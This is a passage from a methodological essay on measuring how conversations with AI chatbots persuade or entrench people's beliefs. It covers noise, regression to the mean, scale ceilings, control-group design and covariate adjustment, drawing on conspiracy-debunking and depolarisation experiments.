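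Single questions seem to be a common source of false backfire effects, in which a correction appears to increase belief in the claim it is meant to correct. In an earlier review of 31 studies, three members of the Swire-Thompson team found that single questions made up half of the outcome measures but accounted for 81% of the reported backfire effects.

### Counting the people whose ratings rose

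Noise does the most damage when researchers count individuals. Suppose that nobody's belief changes and that the error in each rating has a standard deviation of 7 points. The change between two ratings contains both errors, so its standard deviation is

7 × √2 ≈ 9.9 points

A rise of 5 points is about half a standard deviation, so if the changes are normally distributed, about 31% of people will rise by at least that much and another 31% will fall by at least that much. About 16% will rise by 10 points or more. These ratings are not unusually poor, since errors of this size give a reliability of 0.88 in a group with a standard deviation of 20 points.

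Swire-Thompson and colleagues measured how often this happens with real claims. In two experiments, 388 and 532 Americans rated 21 false claims and 21 true ones from 0 to 10, then rated them again three weeks later. The false claims ranged from familiar ones, such as a common explanation of the gender pay gap, to obscure ones, such as that the British spread Marmite is mostly meat. After each initial rating, people in the correction group learned whether the claim was true or false and read a short explanation. People in the control group only gave ratings. The researchers assigned people to groups at random only in the second experiment. In the first, they ran the two groups at different times.

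In both experiments, a backfire meant a rise of at least 2 points in someone's belief in a false claim. In the first, this happened in 12.7% of cases after a correction and 24.0% without one. The figures in the second were similar, at 14.1% and 24.8%, although the sentence reporting them swaps the two groups. With only the correction group, a researcher could have concluded that corrections backfire on about one person in eight. But rises this large were about twice as common in the control group, where no correction could have caused them.

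Some of the rise in the control group was real. Average belief in the false claims rose slightly over the three weeks, by 0.22 to 0.25 standard deviations, probably because people tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before. This rise could have hidden a backfire, so the researchers also compared corrected beliefs with the control group's first ratings. Corrected beliefs were still much lower.

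Backfire rates varied widely between claims, from about 3% to 34% in the second experiment, and tended to be highest for the claims on which belief was measured least reliably. Across the 21 claims, the rank correlation between reliability and backfire rate was −0.61 in the first experiment and −0.73 in the second. Reliability was estimated from the control groups and backfire rates from the correction groups, so the correlation does not come from counting the same people's errors twice. How important people considered a claim did not predict its backfire rate. Unfamiliar claims backfired more often, but belief in them was also measured less reliably, and 21 claims are too few to easily separate the effects of unfamiliarity and unreliable measurement.

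Low reliability can mean that people answered carelessly or that they had no settled view and made up an answer on the spot. A made-up answer would be different if the question were asked again, so it counts as measurement error even if the participant tried hard. This matters for studies of entrenchment because someone who has never thought about a topic, such as Marmite, has no belief about it to entrench.

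The low count after corrections shows that the corrections reduced belief overall, but they may still have backfired on some people. Suppose again that ratings have the invented errors of 7 points, and that a chatbot lowers the true beliefs of 80% of people by 10 points and raises those of the other 20% by 10 points. About 19% of the chatbot arm's ratings will rise by 5 points or more, compared with 31% in a control arm whose true beliefs don't change. A count of rises therefore cannot show how many people a chatbot entrenched, even with a control arm.

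### Visitors to the DebunkBot website

Costello, Pennycook and Rand, whose conspiracy experiments are described above, also run DebunkBot, a public website where anyone can go through much the same procedure with a conspiracy theory of their own. Dollman (2025) examined the visitors' ratings in *Debunkbot Analysis*. After the conversation, 61% of people were less certain of the theory, 23% gave the same rating as before, and 17% were more certain (figures total 101% because of rounding).

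Noise alone could produce a figure about as large as the 17%, so the chatbot did not necessarily entrench those people. If the chatbot lowered everyone's true belief by exactly 10 points, and each rating had an error with a standard deviation of 7, about 16% of people would still give a higher rating the second time. The site has no control arm, so nobody knows how many visitors would have given a higher rating after a chat about something else.

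The slider is another source of false change. It starts at 50, so a visitor who skips the first question is recorded at 50. If that visitor really believes the theory at 80 and answers properly after the chat, their certainty appears to rise by 30 points. Someone who answers 80 and then skips the second question appears to lose 30 points, so skipped questions also inflate the 61%.

Some of the 17% may also have started out rejecting the theory. Dollman's figures include people who gave it a 0, and 6% of all visitors rated it 0 both times. A visitor who went from 20 to 35 became more certain of the theory but moved away from their initial disbelief, which is the opposite of entrenchment. Before the chat, a language model checked whether visitors had described a conspiracy theory. It classified 44% of those who wrote at least 30 characters as not having described one, and two-thirds of these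 people continued anyway. Others claimed to believe that birds aren't real, presumably as a joke.

The chatbot may still have entrenched some visitors. The count could even be too low, because 9% of visitors answered 100 both times, and a person at 100 cannot report becoming more certain. The visitors also don't resemble the public. They chose to visit a site that invited them to test their beliefs against an AI, most were Democrats, and more of them had a doctorate than had stopped at a high school diploma.

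### The ends of the scale and round numbers

Ceilings and floors on a rating scale make change toward them harder to see. Suppose everyone in a group has a true belief of 95, their errors have a standard deviation of 7, and anyone whose answer would exceed 100 clicks 100. The ceiling cuts off some of the high errors, so the average rating is 94.0. If a chatbot raises their true belief by 5 points, the average rating rises only 3.2 points, to 97.2. If it lowers their true belief by 5 points, the average rating falls 4.3 points, to 89.8.

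Among firm believers, persuasion is easier to detect than entrenchment of the same size, because the scale's ceiling cuts off part of any rise in belief. A control arm does not fix this, since the ceiling still limits the rise measured in the chatbot arm. Near 0, the floor similarly cuts off part of any further fall among people who firmly reject a claim.

Counting only large rises makes the ceiling more of a problem, because someone who starts at 9 or 10 on a scale that ends at 10 cannot rise by 2 points. Swire-Thompson and colleagues argue instead that their method reduces ceiling effects, because it counts a move from 8 to 10 the same as a move from 3 to 10. They found that corrections of strongly believed claims were no more likely to backfire than other corrections, and significantly less likely to in the second experiment. The scale's upper limit produced part of that result, so the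 result is weaker evidence than it appears against the theory that corrections backfire on firm believers.

People also prefer round numbers. Someone whose belief sits at about 75 may answer 70 one day and 80 the next, a difference of 10 points when the belief has barely changed. Swire-Thompson and colleagues required a rise of 2 points on their 11-point scale, partly because a person at 7.5 could round down the first time and up the second. The threshold removed that error, but a quarter of the control group's ratings still passed it.

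Rounding distorts average changes less than it distorts counts of people who changed. Suppose everyone rounds to the nearest 10 and true beliefs are spread evenly between the round numbers. If a chatbot raises everyone's true belief by 3 points, 30% of people cross a rounding boundary and their ratings rise by 10 points, while everyone else's stay the same. The average rating still rises by 3 points, but a count would suggest that the chatbot strongly affected 30% of people and had no effect on the rest.

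The cancellation fails when beliefs bunch up at a few ratings. On the DebunkBot site, 23% of people gave the same rating both times, and most of them (18% of everyone) gave 0, 50 or 100. Some of those at 50 were probably undecided, while others may have used 50 for any belief they weren't sure of or never touched the slider. A small real change in such a belief usually wouldn't show up in the ratings.

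### Whether asking first changes the effect

Asking people what they believe before a conversation could change how they respond to it. They may feel pressure to be consistent with their first answer, or guess what the study is about and give the answers they think the researchers want. For this reason, many survey researchers have measured opinions only afterwards, so they cannot measure how each person changed and need much larger samples.

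Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, ran six studies to test whether measuring opinions beforehand changes the estimated effect of a treatment. The estimates were much the same with and without the first measurement, and far more precise with it. Jordan and colleagues report that, by Clifford and colleagues' calculations, a study that measures opinions only afterwards needs about 1,000 people to detect an effect of 0.2 standard deviations with 80% power. A study that also measures them beforehand needs between 200 and 600, depending on how strongly the two measurements correlate.

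Failing to find a difference in a few studies is weak evidence that there is none. Liu and Zhang (2026) show this in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments* with data from one of the six studies, in which 453 people answered two versions of a question about welfare spending. They altered the data so that the first question appeared to shift answers to the second by 0.20 points on a three-point scale. The standard test did not detect this shift, even though the effect the study set out to measure was only 0.28 points.

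Jordan and colleagues ran a much larger partial replication, giving six short political experiments to 13,163 American adults from three survey panels. Each person took part in all six, with a single measurement in two and repeated measurements in the other four, chosen at random. In three of the experiments, people gave an opinion, read a message and gave their opinion again, which is the design closest to a chatbot study. In the other three, they answered two versions of a question, such as one about "welfare" and one about "assistance to the poor".

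Six experiments in three panels gave 18 comparisons, and in 16 of them the effect was smaller when researchers asked people beforehand as well as afterwards. The average reduction was 20% (95% confidence interval 11.5% to 28.5%). In one panel, for example, telling people that foreign aid takes up about 1% of the federal budget raised support for it by 11.1 points on a 100-point scale when researchers asked only afterwards, and by 6.8 points when they also asked beforehand. The reduction was 21% in the three experiments that resemble a chatbot study.

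The gain in precision was larger. With equal sample sizes, repeated measurement cut the standard error (how much an estimate varies by chance) by a median of 49%. Jordan and colleagues simulated a true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. With about 400 people, estimates from repeated measurement were too small on average, but they missed the true value by an average of only 0.052, compared with 0.079 for a single measurement. With about 1,600 people, the two designs were equally accurate. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, a later version of the study, still recommends repeated measurement for many purposes.

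Consistency with the first answer is a plausible cause of the shrinkage. The shrinkage was much larger among people who correctly reported whether their answer had changed, and nearly absent among the rest. But the messages affected who reported correctly, so Jordan and colleagues treat this comparison only as suggestive. The effects were also very slightly smaller when more questions separated the two measurements, though they should have been larger if people were simply sticking to an answer they remembered.

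A control arm does not remove this problem, because its members also answer beforehand. The comparison is fair, but it estimates the chatbot's effect on people who have just committed to a number. If consistency pressure is the cause, it should hold people near their first answer whichever way the chatbot pushes them. It might then shrink a 5-point effect to 4 points, whether the effect is entrenching or persuasive, but it should not turn one into the other. This reasoning extrapolates from the six experiments, which tested short messages and question wordings rather than conversations.

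### What to collect in a new study

A new study should ask two or three parallel questions about each belief before the conversation and repeat them in the same words afterwards. If a language model writes a personal summary of each participant's belief, as in the conspiracy experiments, it can write a second version at the same time. A researcher can use the extra starting measure to correct the estimated slope for measurement error when testing whether the starting belief predicts the change.

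The slider should have no starting position, and the software should record whether the participant moved it. A separate question about certainty lets people at 0 or 100 show that their view has hardened. Participants should also confirm which side they are on before random assignment, so that researchers don't mistake a rise among people who reject the claim for entrenchment.

The control arm should answer the same questions after the same interval, preferably after a conversation of similar length, because a demanding chat may make people forget their first answers more than waiting would. The control arm then serves as a retest group, so researchers can report the correlation between first and second answers and the size of the error for each question, along with the share of people at each end of the scale. Asking both arms again some weeks later would help separate passing moods from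 lasting beliefs.

To test whether the initial belief questions affect the result, researchers can skip them for a random fifth of participants in each arm. They still need to know which side of the issue those participants favored, which they could learn from a survey some weeks earlier.

More questions also give people more reason to quit. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, point out that the promised gain in precision assumes the design does not reduce the sample. Asking the extra questions before random assignment helps, because people who quit then shrink the sample but do not make the study's arms differ. The benefit of each added question also diminishes quickly. If one question has a reliability of 0.8 and the errors are independent, a second raises reliability to 0.89, a third to 0.92 and a fourth to 0.94.

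## Choosing participants and a comparison group

Researchers who want to debunk a belief need participants who hold it, and researchers who study entrenchment need participants who have taken a side, so both usually select people by their first rating. This selection causes a predictable drift toward the mean in later ratings. Researchers can use a comparison group to remove the drift from their results only if its members were selected the same way.

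### How much drift selection adds

The formula for the expected drift of a single starting rating also works for a group's average. When a researcher admits people because of their starting belief, their average should change by about

−(1 − ρ)(mean of those selected − μ)

even if no one's belief has changed. Here μ is the average of everyone the researcher could have admitted before applying the cutoff.

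In an invented example, the mean μ is 75 and the reliability ρ is 0.8. If the people who pass the cutoff average 81, their expected change from regression to the mean is (0.8 − 1) × (81 − 75) = −1.2 points. If the researcher admits only the firmest believers, who average 96, the expected change is (0.8 − 1) × (96 − 75) = −4.2 points. The firmest believers show the same expected change if the researcher admits everyone and later analyzes them separately.

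The drift arises because the cutoff excludes people whose answers would have moved the other way. Suppose the cutoff is 50. Someone with a true belief of 45 may answer 55 in a passing mood, join the study and answer lower the next time. Someone with a true belief of 55 may answer 45 for a similar reason, but the cutoff keeps them out, so the study never records their higher second answer.

A cutoff also distorts the spread of the ratings. Because everyone in the sample starts at 50 or above but can finish below it, the final ratings will be more spread out than the starting ones even without any real change, which a researcher could mistake for polarisation. The narrower range of starting ratings also makes the correlation between first and second ratings too low to use for ρ in the formula. The slope from regressing untreated people's second ratings on their first is a better guide, because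 selecting people by their first rating doesn't change a straight-line slope.

Researchers can avoid most of the drift by using one rating to choose participants and a later one to measure their starting belief. In the example, people who averaged 81 in a recruitment survey would average about 79.8 when the study began a few weeks later, and still about 79.8 at the end if nothing changed their minds. This method works only if the errors in the two ratings are independent, so a screening question a few minutes before the study would not be enough.

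Averaging several early ratings also reduces regression to the mean. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment on attitudes to universal basic income, defined each person's baseline as the mean of their pre-treatment ratings. In the invented example, averaging three ratings with independent errors would cut the expected drift of a group selected to average 96 from 4.2 points to 1.6.

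### The conspiracy-belief experiments

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that earlier corrections of conspiracy theories failed because the counterevidence was not compelling or tailored enough, so they had a chatbot argue against each participant's own theory. In the first experiment (753 people analyzed), belief fell by 17.0 points more than in a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. In the second (1,302 people analyzed), the difference was 12.8 points.

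The same team's 2026 paper tested variations of the same procedure in two experiments, with 2,193 people analyzed in total. The cutoff, a starting rating of at least 50, was mild. In the second experiment, only 126 of the 1,167 people who remained after earlier exclusions rated their theory below 50. The final sample of 903 had an average starting belief of 80.7. Assuming the people below the cutoff averaged 30, the average before the cutoff was about 75. With a reliability of 0.8, the formula predicts a drift of about −1.2 points.

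That is close to the controls' actual fall of 1.4 points (95% confidence interval from almost zero to 2.8), so ordinary noise is enough to explain the fall. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the debunking conversation and by 11.8 after a single tailored message from the AI. After adjusting for starting belief, the conversation lowered belief by 13.2 points more than the unrelated chat did (95% confidence interval 10.4 to 16.0).

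Costello and colleagues also counted people who crossed the midpoint. Of those who started above 50, 23.1% finished below it after the debunking conversation, compared with 1.5% of controls. The count excluded people who started at exactly 50, for whom a one-point drop was enough to cross. In the debunking arm, 7 of the 12 people who started at 50 finished below it.

In the first experiment, two of the eight arms tested whether the fall in belief came from how the researchers measured it. In the standard procedure, participants describe their theory, explain the evidence for it and then rate their belief in the theory. Explaining the evidence might briefly raise their confidence, which would later fall back whatever the chatbot wrote. Participants in one arm therefore rated their belief before explaining the evidence. If explaining had inflated the standard ratings, this arm's ratings should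 have been lower. They were slightly higher, at 82.5 compared with 80.5, a difference that chance could explain. Belief then fell by 10.3 points in this arm and 10.9 in the standard one.

The other arm changed the statement people rated. A language model writes this statement from the participant's answers and often includes the evidence they cited, so a lower rating might mean only that they had stopped believing one piece of evidence. In this arm the model left the evidence out, and belief still fell by 13.3 points, so people seem to have doubted the theory itself.

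Neither arm tests for regression to the mean. Both used the same cutoff as the standard arm and gave everyone the debunking conversation, so regression to the mean affects their results about as much as the standard arm's. They were also too small to reliably detect differences under about 6 points, and 6 points is more than half of the standard arm's fall.

Regression to the mean should be largest among people with the highest starting ratings, so Costello and colleagues also plotted the fall in belief against the starting rating. In both experiments, belief fell after the debunking conversation even among the fifth of participants who started highest. This is weak evidence in the first experiment, because people who start near 96 could fall by several points through regression to the mean alone. It is much stronger evidence in the second, because the average fall among controls was close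 to zero at every starting rating. The estimated effect relative to controls was 14.1 points for people one standard deviation below the average starting belief and 12.3 points for people one standard deviation above it, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.56).

Uneven dropout can undo the benefits of random assignment. In the second experiment, 5.1% of people in the debunking conversation never gave a final rating, compared with 2.4% of controls and 0.8% of people who read the single message (p = 0.002). Technical failures caused eight of the 26 losses. If most of the other 18 were believers whom the chatbot had annoyed, losing them would make it look more persuasive than it was.

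Costello and colleagues tested this by assuming that none of the 26 had changed their minds, which lowered the estimated effect of the conversation only from 13.2 to 12.5 points. Even if the 18 people missing from the debunking arm had all risen from 80 to 100 and the five missing controls had all fallen from 80 to 0, the difference between the arms would still be about 9.5 points.

### When a person's own rating sets the direction

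Some studies use each participant's rating to decide whether the chatbot should try to raise or lower it. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, an experiment by Teng and colleagues, 53 people rated how immoral eight events were on a scale from 1 to 9. One event was a manager promoting a relative despite her poor performance. After each rating, they talked with a chatbot for five minutes. Four of these conversations were about the event they had just rated, and the other four were about a neutral topic, such as cats and dogs. In the conversations about events, the chatbot tried to lower ratings above 5 and raise ratings below 5. For ratings of exactly 5, it chose a direction at random.

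Under this rule, the chatbot usually pushes ratings in the direction they would drift anyway, and a pooled control average can hide that drift. Suppose half of the ratings are 3, half are 7, and the reliability is 0.8. Without persuasion, the low ratings should average 3.4 the second time and the high ratings 6.6. The pooled control average stays at 5, so the ratings appear stable. In the persuasion condition, the same drift moves both groups 0.4 points in the direction the chatbot was pushing, and the researcher mistakes it for an effect of the chatbot.

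The paper's main comparisons have this weakness. The pooled control average was 5.40 before the chat, 5.40 just after it and 5.37 two weeks later. Among people who had both kinds of persuasion, the ratings the chatbot tried to raise rose immediately from 3.19 to 4.44, and those it tried to lower fell from 7.49 to 7.10.

The researchers also calculated a persuasion index by dividing the change in the intended direction by the starting rating. But for control events, they counted every rise as positive and every fall as negative, so opposite drifts partly cancelled out. Immediately after the chats, the index was 0.087 for persuasion and −0.020 for control. In the invented example, drift alone would produce 0.095 for persuasion and 0.038 for control, so an index of 0.087 is not by itself evidence that the chatbot persuaded anyone.

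Teng and colleagues addressed the problem in a supplementary analysis that split the control events at a rating of 5. Neither the high nor the low control ratings changed significantly over the five minutes. The ratings that the chatbot targeted changed significantly more than the matching controls (p = 0.045 for high ratings and p = 0.008 for low ones). This is the right comparison, and it supports an immediate effect in both directions.

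Two weeks later, the high control ratings had fallen (p = 0.005) and the low ones had risen slightly, as expected from regression to the mean. The high ratings that the chatbot had lowered stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the persuasion lasted, but the gap between these ratings and the high control ratings narrowed. The significant difference between the two trends (p = 0.033) suggests that part of the effect faded, while the same downward drift seen in the control group kept the persuaded ratings low.

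Some of the effect may have survived. Measuring it would require comparing how much persuaded ratings changed from the first rating to the follow-up with how much control ratings that started on the same side of 5 changed over the same period. The paper instead reports that the effect grew over the two weeks. It bases this claim on how far the persuaded ratings had moved from their starting point, and that movement includes two weeks of drift.

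The follow-up analysis of low ratings included about 20 people, too few to settle how much of the immediate rise remained. If the difference between a person's persuaded and control changes has a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an assumed figure), the average for 20 people has a margin of error of about 0.7 points either way. An immediate rise of 1.25 points is larger than that margin, but a later drift of 0.4 points is not, so the lack of a significant drift is only weak evidence that there was no drift. With 200 people, the margin would shrink to about 0.2 points.

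A study of this kind can avoid splitting its sample by scoring both conditions the same way. The researcher labels each control rating with the direction in which the chatbot would have pushed it, and counts movement in that direction as positive. Drift toward the mean then adds the same amount to both conditions, so it cancels out when the researcher compares them.

Another solution is to choose the direction of persuasion without looking at the participant's opinion. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), an experiment with 616 people and spoken conversations, used an opinion scale from 0 ("not far enough") to 10 ("too far"). Its two persuasive arms, one for each end of the scale, started with similar average opinions. Each arm had people on both sides, so their drifts toward the mean should roughly cancel out.

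A control arm is still useful in such a design. Opinions moved by 1.13 points toward "not far enough" in one persuasive arm and by 0.18 toward "too far" in the other, while the control group moved by 0.22 toward "not far enough". Relative to the controls, the two effects were 0.91 and 0.40 points, which are much closer in size than the raw changes.

### Chatbots that push people toward the middle

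Walter (2025), in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization*, tested a chatbot that tried to make everyone more moderate. In the first of two experiments, 811 Americans chose one of seven options on US support for Ukraine, from stopping it altogether (1) to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win (7). Walter excluded people who chose option 4, which was to keep support at its current level, and measured how far everyone else's answers were from it before and after a chat of up to six minutes.

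Excluding people who first chose 4 creates a drift toward the middle. When the remaining participants answer again, some who first chose 3 or 5 will choose 4. In the whole population, people moving from 4 to 3 or 5 would balance them, but those people are not in the study. The exclusion removed many people, because 4 was the most popular choice.

The 418 people in the first experiment's comparison group also discussed Ukraine with a chatbot, so they were not an untreated group. The paper calls this chatbot neutral, although Walter instructed it to validate people's opinions and leave them with "stronger confidence in their chosen stance". An earlier version of the paper, released in September 2025, more accurately describes it as confirming participants' existing views.

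After the chat, 32.8% of people in the depolarisation arm were closer to the middle and 4.6% were further away, compared with 9.1% and 6.7% in the comparison arm. Average distance from the middle fell by 0.39 scale points more in the depolarisation arm (standard error 0.07). Both arms went through the same exclusion, so drift does not explain the difference.

The difference could, however, reflect both one chatbot pulling people toward the middle and the other holding them in place or pushing them outward. The political experiments by Rathje and colleagues give a rough idea of how large the second effect could be. Their sycophantic chatbot raised extremity by 2.68 percentage points compared with a chat about pets, or about 0.16 points on a seven-point scale. If Walter's comparison chatbot did the same, the depolarisation chatbot's own effect was about 0.23 points, well below the reported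 0.39 but still a real effect.

The second experiment was about whether the US should reduce immigration, and compared the chatbot with human persuaders and a written list of arguments. Walter again excluded people at the midpoint, and this time every group received some form of persuasion. Average distance from the midpoint fell by 0.14 points after the chatbot, 0.10 after the human persuaders (not statistically significant) and 0.24 after the text. Walter concludes that all three reduced polarisation.

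Noise could account for much or all of these falls. The human persuaders, who answered the same questions, started an average of 1.87 points from the midpoint. If the population's average opinion is near the midpoint, the drift formula gives a fall of 0.15 points for people who start that far out when the reliability is 0.92, and 0.24 points when it is 0.87. Both reliabilities are plausible for a single question, even when people answer it twice in one sitting.

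The persuaders' opinions give another reason for doubt. Walter paid them a bonus for changing their partner's mind, and nobody was assigned to change theirs. Yet their opinions moved 0.12 points closer to the middle (p = 0.010), about as much as those of people who talked with the chatbot. Arguing for moderation may have moderated their views, as Walter suggests, or their views may have drifted toward the middle anyway.

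Random assignment makes the comparisons among the three methods fair, and Walter found no significant differences between them in final distance from the middle. But we would expect similar falls in that distance whether all three methods worked about equally well or none of them worked. Neither of Walter's experiments included an untreated arm. The first still shows that the two chatbots had different effects, but the second does not establish that any of the three methods reduced polarisation.

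### What a control conversation should match

Controls who answer again almost immediately are a poor match for people who have had a long conversation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a set of experiments with British adults, the persuasive conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

Suppose the two ratings correlate at 0.95 among controls who answer again immediately and at 0.8 among people who have had a conversation. In the hypothetical group of firm believers, who average 96 when μ is 75, regression to the mean alone would lower the controls' ratings by about 1 point and the conversation group's by 4.2. The researcher would then wrongly attribute the difference of about 3 points to persuasion by the chatbot.

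This mismatch does less harm if the study admits people regardless of their opinion and fixes the chatbot's stance in advance. The drift then averages out to about zero in each arm, however long people wait. Matching matters most in studies that select believers, compare people with opposing views, or let people's own ratings set the direction.

The control conversation should also be about as long and demanding as the real one, without touching on the belief. In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told the control chatbot to ask about people's experiences and opinions in some depth. They randomly assigned each control participant one of three topics, so that the result would not depend on a single arbitrary choice. One topic, the American medical system, is close to some conspiracy theories, such as the idea that drug companies hide cures. They told the chatbot to avoid conspiracy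 theories, politics and religion.

Waiting for a partner can also create unequal delays. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared AI with human persuaders and used an AI chat on a neutral, non-political topic as its control. Participants assigned a human sometimes had to wait for one to become free. The researchers found that this wait had not affected the AI's advantage over humans.

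Participants in both arms should have the same chance to recall their first answer. Walter had everyone describe their favourite holiday between the chat and the final question. In the conspiracy experiments, the final question reminded everyone of the statement they had rated. But the researchers gave each participant's exact rating only to the debunking chatbot, which could have mentioned it. Any such reminder would probably have kept people closer to their first answer, making the debunking look weaker than it was.

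Walter used a control chat about Ukraine because an unrelated chat would leave two differences between the arms. One group would have heard persuasive arguments and also spent several minutes thinking about the issue. This is a fair concern, but a chat about the issue can change opinions even if the chatbot isn't trying to persuade anyone.

*The AI's Poker Face* included both a control group and a non-directive chatbot. Opinions moved 0.54 points toward "not far enough" after the non-directive chat, compared with 0.22 points among controls. If the non-directive chat had been the only comparison, the estimated effects of the two persuasive chatbots would have been 0.59 and 0.72 points instead of 0.91 and 0.40, so the second chatbot would have appeared to have the larger effect.

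If possible, a study should compare the persuasive conversation with both an unrelated chat and a non-directive chat about the issue. The first comparison measures the conversation's total effect, including any effect of thinking about the issue, and the second measures how much the persuasion adds. The unrelated chat is more important for a study of entrenchment, because a chatbot could entrench people simply by getting them to repeat their own reasons.

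### Reading a follow-up

Drift can continue after a conversation ends, as passing moods lift and people forget their first answers. The control group therefore has to answer the follow-up too, and the effect at each measurement is the difference between the arms. Suppose belief in the chatbot arm is 11 points below its starting level both right after the conversation and two months later, while belief in the control arm is down 1 point at first and 4 points after two months. The effect has then shrunk from 10 points to 7, even though the change in the chatbot arm looks permanent.

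Regression to the mean can also hide real entrenchment. If a chatbot entrenches firm believers, their later drift toward the average will make the entrenchment seem to wear off, even if the whole effect remains. A researcher who follows only the people who used the chatbot would then wrongly conclude that it did no lasting harm.

Dropout can also bias a follow-up. In the first of the 2024 conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues contacted participants again after about 12 days. Among those who had started at 50 or above, 78.0% of the debunking arm and 78.7% of the control arm completed the follow-up, and completion was unrelated to how much their beliefs had changed. Equal return rates alone would be less reassuring, because stubborn believers could drop out of the debunking arm while an equal number of other people drop out of the control arm after a dull chat. Costello and colleagues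 report that the debunking effect had not substantially changed after two months.

In Walter's first experiment, 70.1% of participants took part in a follow-up an average of 29 days later. Walter ran it under a different researcher's name, with a new layout and extra questions, so that people would not connect it with the original study. Disguising a follow-up this way reduces the pressure to stay consistent or to please the researcher. The difference between the two chatbots was still statistically significant at the follow-up.

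To check for bias from missing participants, Walter compared the immediate effect among people who later returned with the effect in the full sample. The two were nearly identical, so the returners had responded to the chat much like everyone else, but this does not show whether the people who did not return kept their new opinions. The follow-up still compares the depolarisation chatbot with one that reinforced people's views, so a lasting gap could mean that one group stayed moderate, the other stayed entrenched, or both.

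## Estimating the average effect in a randomised study

After randomly assigning people to an AI arm and a control arm, a researcher still has to turn the ratings into one estimate of the AI's average effect. The simplest estimate is the difference in average final beliefs, which ignores the starting beliefs. Another is the difference in average gain scores. The third is covariate adjustment, which Costello and colleagues used in their 2026 conspiracy study. All three have the same form:

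estimate = difference in average final belief − b × difference in average starting belief

Each difference is the AI arm's average minus the control arm's. Comparing final beliefs sets b to 0, and comparing gain scores sets it to 1. Covariate adjustment sets b to the regression slope that best predicts final beliefs from starting beliefs among people in the same arm.

### Why random assignment makes all three work

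Over many repetitions of a study, random assignment would give the two arms the same average starting belief, so the term multiplied by b would average zero for any fixed b. Comparing final beliefs and comparing gain scores therefore both give unbiased estimates. Covariate adjustment is slightly biased in small samples because it estimates b from the same people whose averages it is correcting. That bias shrinks faster than the margin of error as the sample grows, and it is usually negligible with a few hundred people.

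The starting ratings do not have to be accurate, because random assignment balances their errors as well as the true beliefs. Noise in the ratings flattens the slope, b. If the reliability is 0.8 and nobody's belief changes, b is 0.8 instead of 1. The flatter slope causes problems when the groups were not randomised, but it is the right one to use in a randomised study, because b has to predict final beliefs from the ratings people actually gave.

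### How precise each estimate is

Suppose ratings have the same variance, σ², before and after the conversation, and let r be the correlation between a person's starting and final beliefs within an arm. The variance of an estimate is proportional to the variance of Y − bX, which is

σ² × (1 + b² − 2br)

Setting b to 0 gives σ², and setting it to 1 gives 2(1 − r)σ². The minimum is (1 − r²)σ², when b equals r. With equal spread, r is also the regression slope, so in a large sample covariate adjustment automatically uses the best value of b.

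| Estimate | b | Relative variance | If r = 0.8 | If r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in final beliefs | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Difference in gain scores | 1 | 2(1 − r) | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| Covariate adjustment | r | 1 − r² | 0.36 | 0.91 |

The number of people a study needs is proportional to the variance. If comparing final beliefs would take 1,000 people and r is 0.8, gain scores need 400 and covariate adjustment needs 360. If r is only 0.3, gain scores need 1,400, because subtracting a noisy starting rating adds more error than it removes. Gain scores need fewer people than final beliefs only when r is above 0.5. In a large sample, covariate adjustment never needs more people than either, though its advantage over gain scores is small when r is high.

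Gain scores and covariate adjustment both require asking for the belief beforehand, which reduced estimated effects by an average of 20% in the experiments by Jordan and colleagues. If the true effect is 0.2 standard deviations, a 20% reduction is a bias of 0.04. With N people in two equal arms, the variance in squared standard deviations is 4/N for final beliefs alone and 0.36 × 4/N for covariate adjustment with r at 0.8. Adding the squared bias, 0.0016, to the second figure makes the two equal at N = 1,600, about the same size as in Jordan and colleagues' simulation. Below that size, covariate adjustment has the smaller total error despite the bias.

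A study of entrenchment may gain less precision from using the starting rating, because it measures movement toward each person's own side. Its scores are s × (X − 50) before the conversation and s × (Y − 50) after it, where s is +1 or −1 depending on the person's starting side. In the invented group with an average of 50, a standard deviation of 20 and a correlation of 0.8, these scores have a standard deviation of about 12 at the start and 15 at the end, and their correlation is only 0.63. If the variance of the estimated average effect is set to 1 for final scores, it is 0.63 for gain scores and 0.61 for covariate adjustment.

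### When one arm starts higher by chance

Any one study has some imbalance between its arms. Suppose the AI arm happens to start 2 points higher than the control arm, r is 0.8, and the chatbot has no effect. The AI arm should finish 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 points higher, because on average four-fifths of the gap reflects true beliefs and the rest is error that will not recur. The expected estimates are then:

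- difference in final beliefs: +1.6
- difference in gain scores: 1.6 − 2 = −0.4
- covariate adjustment: 1.6 − 0.8 × 2 = 0

Comparing final beliefs leaves the whole lasting gap in the estimate. Comparing gain scores subtracts too much, so the chatbot seems to have lowered belief slightly. If r were 0.3, the expected estimate would be +0.6 from final beliefs, −1.4 from gain scores and 0 from covariate adjustment. Covariate adjustment removes the right amount for both values of r, provided that final beliefs rise with starting beliefs in roughly a straight line.

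These figures are consistent with all three estimates being valid. Across all possible random assignments, the AI arm starts too high as often as too low, and the errors cancel out. But a researcher has only one assignment, and can see from the starting ratings whether the AI arm started too high or too low.

Imbalances of this size are common. With 200 people in each arm and a standard deviation of 20, the arms' average starting beliefs differ by at least 2 points in about a third of studies. A 2-point difference would not be statistically significant in such a study, because it is only one standard error. Researchers should therefore adjust for the starting belief whether or not the arms differ significantly at the start.

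### Letting the slope differ between arms

Ordinary covariate adjustment fits lines with the same slope in both arms. A chatbot may change the slope, for example by moving firm believers more than doubtful ones. The statistician David Freedman showed in 2008 that ordinary adjustment can then be less precise than comparing final beliefs, if the arms differ in size. Lin (2013), in *Agnostic Notes on Regression Adjustments to Experimental Data*, showed that giving each arm its own slope solves the problem in large samples. The regression is

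Y = a + τZ + c(X − X̄) + dZ(X − X̄) + error

where Z is 1 in the AI arm and 0 in the control arm, and X̄ is the average starting belief of everyone in the study. The term with d is the interaction between treatment and starting belief, and τ is the average effect.

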